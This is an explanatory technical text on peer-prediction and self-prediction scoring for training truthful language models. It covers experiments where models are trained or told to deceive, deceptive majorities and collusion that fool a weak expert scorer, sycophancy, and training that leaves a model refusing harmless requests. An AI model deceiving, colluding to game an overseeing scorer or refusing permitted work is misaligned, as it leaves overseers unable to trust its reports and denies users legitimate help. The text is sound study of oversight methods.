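score = ln(xₖ/yₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ/xⱼ)

Here k is the respondent's own answer, xⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, pⱼ is the share the respondent predicted, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second part, summed over all answers, is highest when the respondent's predictions match the actual shares.

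Suppose a large group reviews the proposal from the earlier example, and it is good. Then 80% answer "high". Those with a "high" impression predict that 68% will do so and the rest predict 32%, which gives a geometric mean of 58.5%. The answer "high" therefore earns ln(0.8/0.585) = 0.313 from the first part, while "low" earns −0.621. If the proposal is bad, the two scores swap. A reviewer with a "high" impression thinks there is an 80% chance that the proposal is good, so they expect 0.126 from an honest answer and −0.434 from a lie.

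An honest answer is therefore best even for people who expect to be in the minority. The argument assumes that respondents share a prior, that their impressions are independent once the truth is fixed, and that the group is large. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three respondents in which an honest answer has an expected score of −0.450 and a lie has one of 0.298. Their version works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two possible answers. To score one respondent's answer, it moves a second respondent's prediction up or down according to that answer, then scores the adjusted prediction against a third respondent's answer.

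The serum also differs in how it scores people who all give the same answer regardless of what they believe. If everyone answers "high" and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero. Honest respondents expect to gain 0.126 from the first part and lose the same amount on the second, because their predictions are imperfect. When the two parts are weighted equally, respondents' scores always add up to zero, so the group as a whole gains nothing from honesty, as with balanced payments.

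Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a language model not to give in to users who assert something false. The model answered each true-or-false question several times, and each response was scored as a separate respondent. In each response, the model also predicted how the others would answer. Training reinforced the responses that scored above the group's average. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers gave about the same result.

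The improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the prediction part of the score. A related rule that uses no predictions but rewards rarer answers more also worked, whereas Witkowski and Parkes's version did not. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers causes the improvement. They also stress that the score concerns the model's own belief, not the correct answer. This suits the problem, because a model that gives in to a user often has a better answer than the one it states.

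### A weak expert as the forecaster

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, let a language model make the forecasts that Miller and colleagues' principal calculates. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the *source* and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

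ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where P is the expert's probability. The source therefore earns nothing if its answer tells the expert nothing new about the target's. The rounds cover every pairing of participants with every expert, and a participant's final score is its average as a source. The expert can receive a score too, the sum of the two logarithms, which rewards it for honest forecasts. The experiments did not use this second score.

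To produce the probabilities, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions, each with answers from the source, called "Alice", and the target, called "Bob". They then add the new question and Alice's answer to it, and measure the probability the expert assigns to the exact text of Bob's answer. They repeat the measurement without Alice's answers. The answers include the participants' reasoning, which makes up most of the words and so has the most influence on the score.

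In the reviewer example, a match scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 and a mismatch scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446, so a source's expected score is 0.066 for an honest report and −0.205 for a lie. If the reviewers always say "high", their score depends on the expert. They score 0.307 each if the expert still predicts as if reviewers were honest, but zero if it has learned the pattern, because it then predicts "high" with certainty even without the source's report.

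### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, universal honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. With honest participants and an accurate expert, the expected score is the *mutual information* between two answers, the average amount that one reveals about the other. A participant can't increase this by altering its answer according to some rule. They assume that in any other equilibrium the expert knows how the participants alter their answers, so the proof doesn't cover an expert that hasn't noticed that everyone always says "high". Other equilibria can tie with honesty, since consistently reversed answers carry just as much information as honest ones.

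A second theorem drops the shared prior and instead draws everyone's priors from the same population. It uses two limits. I₀ is the most that one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L₀ is the most that two agents' log probabilities for an answer can differ. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by abandoning honesty if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

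(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, there are four possible answers, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, this requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. (The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would require more than ten times as many.) The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller groups may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover the main training experiment, which had four participants and one expert.

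### Restoring truthfulness

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage by training the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters.

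The questions came from a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on direct quality ratings, whether the ratings came from the same small model or from one with 7 billion parameters.

The result shows that a very weak model can supply a useful training signal without knowing the answers. But most of the participants were honest, so the experiment doesn't test whether the signal still works when deception is common. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not first learned to deceive. So the method restored accuracy that the model had lost by learning to deceive, with little sign that it improved accuracy beyond that.

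### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer prediction worked better when the participants were much larger than the expert, even more than 100 times its size. Direct ratings did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. The pattern also held for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

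The researchers' explanation is that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does more damage. A separate test measured how closely each kind of score correlated with answer correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

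| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to receive lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. Direct ratings by the largest judge had the highest correlation in the table, so a principal with a capable and trustworthy judge should use its ratings directly. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are usually low. When they averaged over whole subjects, the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.50. It was −0.56 for general knowledge, 0.02 for the humanities and about 0.80 for mathematics.

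Model size doesn't fully explain the results. In direct comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, even though a smaller expert with larger participants was supposed to be the favourable arrangement.

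### Deceptive majorities

The theorems concern the case where only one participant becomes dishonest. To see what happens when several do, Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four Llama-3.1-8B participants to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones.

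With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received by changing its own answer. Honesty was better overall by this measure in every group, so joining even a deceptive majority would not have improved a participant's score overall.

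These results on collusion are encouraging but limited, because the deceptive participants were told only in general terms to give false but convincing answers. They did not agree on a particular lie or learn which lies the expert would reward. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion needs further research.

### Working without an expert

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a score that needs no forecasts. It counts how often two models give each combination of answers over many questions, puts the counts in a square table, and bases the reward on the table's determinant. For example, if two honest reviewers both say "high" 34% of the time, both say "low" 34% of the time, and give each mixed combination 16% of the time, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both always say "high", the determinant is zero.

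The paper concludes that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. But consistently swapping the answers leaves the score unchanged, as in Qiu and colleagues' theorem.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use peer prediction to decide how strongly to train each model. Three models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. For each earlier model, r is how much its own answer raises the log probability that the model gives to the reference. Training on that answer has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), which is 0.27 when r is 3 and 0.73 when r is −3.

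Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of questions, for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues attribute the gains to larger corrections for answers that disagree with the reference, which they say need them. But the published formula trains each of the earlier models to repeat its own answer, so it reinforces the least helpful answers most. Only the last model trains on the reference. The gains may be real, but this explanation doesn't account for them. The incentive theorems don't apply either, because no model is rewarded for a high r.

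### When models make the same mistakes

Peer prediction rewards models for reporting what they believe, so if all the models believe the same falsehood, their honest reports will repeat it. No score calculated only from the reports can solve this, because the models could give exactly the same reports in a world where the falsehood was true.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option far more often than the one third expected by chance, and one closely related pair did so 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on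 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Adding more models may provide little new evidence when their errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. With a correlation of ρ, n answers are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at the correlation found here, 30 answers are worth about 1.65.

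Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company agree somewhat more on errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' outputs, found about as much correlation between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

Suppose both reviewers have memorised the same answer key, which labels half of all proposals "high" but is unrelated to their quality. The expert has learned how the two reviewers' reports are related, but doesn't know the key.

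| What both reviewers report | Miller and colleagues' expected log score | Qiu and colleagues' expected score | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own impression | −0.627 | 0.066 | 0.09 |
| The opposite of their impression | −0.627 | 0.066 | 0.09 |
| Always "high" | −0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| What the faulty key says | −0.386 | 0.693 | 0.25 |

Reporting the key scores higher than reporting honest impressions under all three rules, and more than ten times as high under Qiu and colleagues' rule. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers participants who alter their own answers but not participants who report some other information they share. A single reviewer who switched to the key would score lower. But models that learned the key from the same training data could all report it without coordinating, and if they believed it, they would be reporting honestly.

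If the expert had also memorised the key, it could predict the target's answer without seeing the source's answer, and the reward would fall to zero. Weak experts may therefore have a drawback that Qiu and colleagues' tests of deception would not reveal. A small model may be hard to fool with a clever argument but still reward larger models for a shared mistake that it has never encountered. Shared misconceptions might also explain the negative correlation for general knowledge, though nobody has tested this.

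Sometimes a model knows that a popular belief is false but expects other models to repeat it. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "Yes Men", employees who have their own opinion and some idea of what the boss thinks. Scoring them against the boss's report gives them a reason to say what the boss will say. Miller and colleagues recommend asking employees separately for their own opinion and for what they think the boss's is.

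The Bayesian truth serum asks respondents to predict how others will answer as well as to give their own answers. Suppose 70% of respondents believe a myth and predict that 90% will agree with them, while the other 30% know the correct answer and predict that 80% will repeat the myth. The geometric mean of the predictions for the correct answer is about 12%. Because 30% actually give it, the correct answer earns ln(0.30/0.123) = 0.891 from the first part of the score, and the myth earns −0.216. An informed minority can therefore score higher than a mistaken majority. The serum can't help if nobody knows the truth, which is a particular concern when all the respondents are samples from one model.

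Agreement between models can still be useful evidence when their mistakes differ. In the model that *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) presents, a group's wrong answers become more scattered as its members' errors become less correlated, so the correct answer is more often the most common one. The model also includes a "shared-error floor", the probability that every member gives the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect.

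Developers can use questions with known answers to estimate how often models make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. But such questions may be easier than those that developers need peer prediction for, and models that make different mistakes on easy questions may still make the same mistakes on hard ones.

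## Training models to predict their own behaviour

A *self-prediction* is a model's forecast of its own outputs or actions, such as the probability that it will refuse a certain kind of request. Developers can check a self-prediction by running the model and recording what it does, whereas peer prediction relies on other models' reports because the correct answers are missing. Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so accurate self-predictions would make the model easier to monitor.

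Suppose a model predicts that it will refuse 90% of requests to impersonate a real person, but in tests it refuses only 50%. Training can remove the mismatch by lowering the prediction to 50% or by raising the refusal rate to 90%. A score that measures only the match rewards both changes equally. In the election example, the forecast affected the outcome because voters read it. Here the model may not see its prediction when it acts, but the prediction and the behaviour come from the same parameters, so a training step that changes one can change the other.

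### Why it pays to be predictable

The table gives the expected logarithmic score for several combinations of forecast and behaviour.

| Actual refusal rate | Forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | −1.204 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.693 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 100% | 90% | −0.105 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model in the example starts in the first row. Correcting its forecast raises the score by 0.511, but changing its behaviour to match the forecast raises it by 0.879. The honest scores of −0.693, −0.325 and 0 are the negative *entropy* of the behaviour. Entropy measures how unpredictable the behaviour is, and it equals the average loss of a perfect forecaster. A model that controls its own behaviour can reduce this loss by behaving more predictably.

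This incentive also affects a model that is already honest. If q is the refusal rate and p the forecast, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to q is ln(p/(1 − p)). A model that refuses 60% of requests and forecasts 60% can't improve its score by changing the forecast, but it can by refusing more often, because the slope is ln 1.5 = 0.405. Once it refuses 65% of requests, the best forecast is 65% and the slope is 0.619. If training can change both q and p, this model ends up always refusing, while one that starts at 40% ends up never refusing. Both policies get a perfect score, although nobody chose either of them.

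The incentive to become predictable affects training only if the training signal reaches the behaviour. If developers record the behaviour first and train only the forecasts, the records are constants and act like a stop-gradient, so the model gets no credit for becoming predictable. The incentive applies in full when reinforcement learning rewards both the forecasts and the behaviour for agreeing.

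### Forecasts of an earlier version

A different problem with training on recorded behaviour is that the training can change the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the requests in a test, and developers train it to report 70%. The training adjusts parameters that also affect its refusals, and the rate rises to 80%. The model now reports the rate it had before training. Developers can measure the behaviour again and train on the new figure, but this may change the behaviour again, as in repeated retraining.

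In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own measured behaviour. The models were trained to predict, among other things, their "acquiescence gap", a measure of their tendency to agree. After training, the researchers measured the behaviour again and compared the models' forecasts with both the old and the new results, using categories of questions left out of training.

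| Model | Average shift in the gap | Trained model's forecasts and the old behaviour (correlation) | Trained model's forecasts and its new behaviour (correlation) | Untrained model's forecasts and its behaviour (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | 0.713 | 0.719 | −0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.762 |
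| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.463 |

Every model became better at predicting itself, but its behaviour also changed. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the forecasts of Llama, which changed most, partly describe its old behaviour. Their correlations support this for Qwen, whose forecasts fit its old behaviour better, but not for Llama, whose forecasts fit its new behaviour better. Llama's correlation with its new behaviour is less certain because it comes from a smaller sample. Correlations are also a weak test here because they ignore uniform shifts. If all of a model's rates rose by 27 percentage points, forecasts that matched the old rates exactly would still correlate perfectly with the new ones.

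Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether the models had become easier to predict. On DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias in decisions, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218 after training. But Llama had also become more like other models, and the correlation between their average behaviour and Llama's rose by 0.126. Subtracting this second increase from the first leaves a gain of only 0.092 that might be specific to Llama. The same subtraction leaves 0.289 of Gemma's gain of 0.408. Subtracting correlations is a rough correction, but the results show that a model can become more predictable even when nothing rewards it for that.

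### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Labels from an earlier version don't always produce outdated forecasts. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to say how its answer to an exam question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The procedure had four steps:

1. The original model answered each question with and without the hint. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the label was that the answer would change to B.
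2. Training taught the model to produce these labels. A second term in the loss penalised the model for changing its answers to the exam questions themselves.
3. The answers drifted somewhat anyway, so the researchers ran the trained model with and without the hint to find out what it now did.
4. They compared the trained model's explanations with the old labels and with its new behaviour.

The model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better, although it had never received a label based on that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a test of whether it judged people more leniently when they told a story in the first person, and 63% in a test of whether a user's stated role affected refusals. Guo and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the new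 behaviour was simply easier for any outside model to learn.

Without the penalty for changing behaviour, the result reversed. The model's answers drifted further, and its explanations fitted the old version of the model better than the new one. A penalty with about 0.005 times the weight of the explanation term was enough to restore the effect.

A likely reason is that the model learns to explain its answers by reusing the computation that produces them. If so, a change in the answers automatically changes the explanations. Hubinger had suggested the same mechanism in the debate about Predict-O-Matic. Guo and colleagues tested the idea by copying internal activations from one prompt to another and measuring how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the one trained without it.

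The labels still have to be roughly right about the current model. In another experiment, the researchers regenerated the labels at every step so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched, and accuracy collapsed when 60% or fewer did. But the effect also appeared when all the labels came from a Llama model whose explanations initially agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, although accuracy about Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. The level of agreement may have changed during training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate test of learning rates produced evidence against their hypothesis, so agreement is probably not the only condition.

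They then trained the model on unrelated material at the same time, to see whether its explanations would follow deliberate changes in its behaviour. Some of this material was nonsense questions with invented answers. The model saw no explanations of these answers, but it explained its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time. In other runs, the material included warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make a model more sycophantic. The explanations again fitted the changed behaviour better than the original behaviour. Developers might therefore use one fixed set of labels to monitor side effects of later training, at least for the narrow kind of question the model has learned to answer.

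### Rewards for predicting the effect of an edit

Questions about hints are a special case of asking how a change to a prompt would change a model's answer. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), adding a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials. When shown the edit and asked whether its answer would differ, GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same.

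The benchmark includes this task and several others, such as predicting how often a feature will appear in the model's code. A yes-or-no prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a predicted rate scores 1 minus the squared error. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would call certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did, so the prediction scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48.

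A model may score well on such tasks without any self-knowledge. If edits change only 5% of its answers, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure "skill", the improvement over a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs. This also removes the benefit of becoming predictable, because if a model's answers never changed, the simple rule would already predict every outcome correctly and the model would show no skill.

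The researchers rewarded models with the ordinary task score rather than skill, plus a bonus of 0.5 for using the right format. For most tasks, they computed the labels once, from the model as it was before training, and selected examples to balance the outcomes better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two answers to the question about edits made up 42.5% and 57.5% of the examples. Because the labels were fixed, the model couldn't increase its reward by making its behaviour more uniform. The exception was a task in which the model proposed an edit meant to change its answer, and the researchers tested each proposal during training.

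Fixed labels might have gone out of date during training, so Zeng and colleagues also tried recomputing them periodically. They found no significant difference in performance. However, they used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the model's parameters, and this left most of the model's behaviour intact. The result therefore suggests that fixed labels are adequate for light training, but it is weaker evidence about training that changes a model substantially.

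Training on a mixture of tasks improved overall skill in all three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In a second set of examples, drawn from longer conversations, the model had to predict how a judge would rate its behaviour after an edit. Training on these alone improved Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the original benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse, so learning to predict one aspect of behaviour doesn't always help with others.

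In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took their examples from real conversations instead of planting hints. An investigating model looks for surprising behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

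Each investigation provides true and false claims about what would change the behaviour. A claim is true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought them worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge such claims about themselves.

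Both models improved on new investigations, on conversations from a different source and on questions about hints, which the training had not included. On the new investigations, they nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same claims from the conversation alone. Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Some explanations misled capable readers by confidently describing edits that would not have had the claimed effect.

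### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) can also train the behaviour itself, which the experiments above try to leave unchanged. Its method samples an explanation and a behaviour separately, scores how well they agree, and uses a policy gradient to reinforce explanations, behaviours or both. *Explanation training* makes the model describe its behaviour more accurately, while *behaviour training* makes it act more as it says it does.

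Their first experiment uses imaginary coins and scores explanations with the logarithmic rule. A model learns to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins with different biases, and then has to state each coin's probability of heads. An explanation scores higher the more probable it makes the model's own sequence. The researchers used only explanation training here, so an honest explanation scored highest. If training could also have changed the sequences, the model could have earned a perfect score by always writing heads and reporting a 100% chance of heads, whereas an honest description of a coin with a 70% chance of heads earns only −0.611 per flip.

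The model had been told the biases of 50 coins, and explanation training covered another 40 for which it had seen only sequences. On the ten coins held out for testing, the R² between the biases the model stated and the actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model given the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62, so comparing the model with itself worked about as well as giving it the true biases.

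In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B states a rule for handling a category of requests, such as those involving privacy, and separately responds to a request from that category. A jury of language models with different ethical outlooks decides whether the response follows the rule. To test whether the rules were informative, Pres and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict refusals on 400 borderline requests, first without the rule and then with it.

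| Training | Accuracy without the stated rule | Share of remaining errors that the rule removed | Implied accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −9% | 71% |
| Explanations only | 73.2% | 81% | 95% |
| Behaviour only | 78.5% | −29% | 72% |

Explanation training left the model's behaviour about as hard to predict without the rules as before, but made the rules very useful for predicting it. Behaviour training made refusals easier to predict without any rule, but giving Gemini the stated rule then made its predictions worse. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them pushed it towards the behaviour of a typical cautious assistant, which Gemini could already predict.

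The rise in predictability to 78.5% fits the entropy argument but may have another cause. A comparison model was rewarded for responses that judges endorsed without seeing any stated rule, and it became even more predictable, at 81.5%. Using a model as judge to reward responses may therefore increase predictability even when the score doesn't measure self-consistency.

Training only the model's behaviour reduced the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench from 15% to 0.5%, but the model also refused 10% of harmless requests from real conversations. Training behaviour and explanations equally reduced the success rate to 3.5% and kept most of the improvement in the explanations.

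Explanation training can make a model's explanations more accurate by removing limits that the model doesn't follow. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to pursue. The original model writes the policy, although its stated rule implies some limits. After explanation training, the model still writes the policy, but its rule for requests about AI control now mentions only unrelated extreme cases, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems. The jury gives the new explanation a perfect score for consistency. An auditor learns more from it about what the model will do, but the model is no safer.

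Pres and colleagues also found that simpler versions of the method tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which almost any response can satisfy. A model that claimed to refuse everything and did so would also be perfectly consistent. To prevent these outcomes, they used structured questions, limits on how far behaviour could drift, and a separate penalty for unnecessary refusals. These measures were not enough with Qwen3-8B. It complied with nearly every training request, so the training data rarely tested when it would refuse, and a vague rule scored as well as a precise one.

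### Does good self-prediction show self-knowledge?

A model that predicts itself well might have *privileged access*, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. It might instead rely on general knowledge of how language models behave. Researchers distinguish these explanations by testing whether another model given the same evidence can predict the first one equally well.

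In their main study, Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison across nine tests of behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and misuse of tools. They asked 12 models or model configurations how often they would behave in certain ways, without training them to answer such questions. The figures are average correlations between predicted and measured rates.

| Information provided | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Correlation |
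|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's past behaviour | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's past behaviour | A separate model, about the first | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
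| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself never worked better than the alternatives. When models were given the exact test questions, their answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The measured behaviour of other models was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. Models that saw only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

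On some tests, models behave so similarly that there is little individual behaviour to know about. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to a model ranges from about 4% on tests of ability to about 97% on some tests that involve using tools. A lack of differences between models therefore can't explain the weak self-reports on those tool-use tests. They may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction from its opening, since even the exact questions showed only the starting situation.

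Training might give models access to information about themselves that untrained models lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, though Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B showed one on a single task. In their study, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. This comparison is not decisive, because a more capable outside model can hide an advantage that the weaker model has over equally capable models. A difference in capability is a harder way to explain Karvonen and colleagues' result, because that result held in both directions.

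The main evidence for privileged access comes from an earlier study by Binder and colleagues (2024), which introduced the comparison. Blandfort and Pawar report that Binder and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence of such access. Karvonen and colleagues cite the study as finding none, but its subtitle, "Language models can learn about themselves by introspection", fits Blandfort and Pawar's description better.

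Guo and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's explanations can follow changes in its own behaviour that weren't described in its training labels, and that the explanations and the behaviour share internal computation. It doesn't show that an outside model given examples of the new behaviour would do worse at explaining it. The result supports a limited form of access, in which a model reports what it would answer to a particular prompt by partly working out the answer.

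Such access wouldn't necessarily extend to general habits. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on about 30,000 questions about their responses to single prompts, such as what the second word would be. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new types of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model computes its answer to a prompt while reading it, so training only has to connect that computation to a report, whereas a refusal rate across thousands of situations doesn't appear in any single computation. They propose looking for such rates in a model's activations.

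A developer who wants accurate forecasts may not care whether a model bases them on general knowledge or on knowledge of itself. The source matters when the model differs from others in some unusual or hidden way, because general knowledge would then fail just when the developer most needs the model's own account.

### Rewarding a model's most common answer

Self-prediction can also replace an answer key. A developer asks a model the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and rewards every response that matches it. This in effect trains the model to predict its own most common answer.

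Suppose 40% of a model's responses to a mathematics question are correct, 35% give the same wrong answer, and the remaining 25% are spread across other answers. The majority vote picks the correct answer. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and leaves the relative shares of the others unchanged.

| Round | Most common answer | Second most common | All others |
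|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

After four rounds, the model answers correctly 91.4% of the time. If the error instead starts at 40% and the correct answer at 35%, the table stays the same, but its first column of percentages now describes the error, and the model's accuracy falls from 35% to 5%. The rewards are identical in the two cases, so the developer cannot tell from the training signal which one is happening.

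Chance also matters when the lead is this small. A vote over 64 responses would pick the 40% answer over the 35% answer only about 68% of the time, and raising this to 98% would take roughly 1,200 responses. If the wrong answer wins the first few votes, training can give it a lasting lead.

The method can still raise average accuracy across many questions. Suppose the correct answer is the model's most common answer on 60 questions out of 100, and the error is its most common answer on the other 40, with the shares above. Accuracy starts at 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 35% = 38% and approaches 60% as the model gives its most common answer more and more often. But on the other 40 questions, the model goes from being right about a third of the time to almost never. It also stops showing its uncertainty by varying its answers.

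*Test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, applies this reward to test questions without using their correct answers. It roughly tripled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The trained model also became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can improve its answers to another and change later votes. It would be impossible if, as in the example, each question stood alone and its first vote were final.

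Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong label often gives the right reward. If the most common answer is wrong and makes up 10% of the responses, and the correct answer makes up 5%, the other 85% are also wrong and rightly get no reward. The signal is therefore less harmful than the labels' accuracy suggests, but the correct responses to that question get no reward either.

The entropy argument implies that if such training continues for too long, the model will give the same answer to every question, because it then always agrees with its own majority and earns the highest possible reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on majority votes at first improved mathematical accuracy about as much as training on correct answers. After longer training, accuracy collapsed as the model learned to give the same answer whatever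 the question.

### Rewarding confidence

A developer can also reward each answer with the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, instead of taking a vote. In the first example, the correct answer gets ln 0.40 = −0.916 and the most common wrong answer gets ln 0.35 = −1.050. The average reward is again the negative entropy, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

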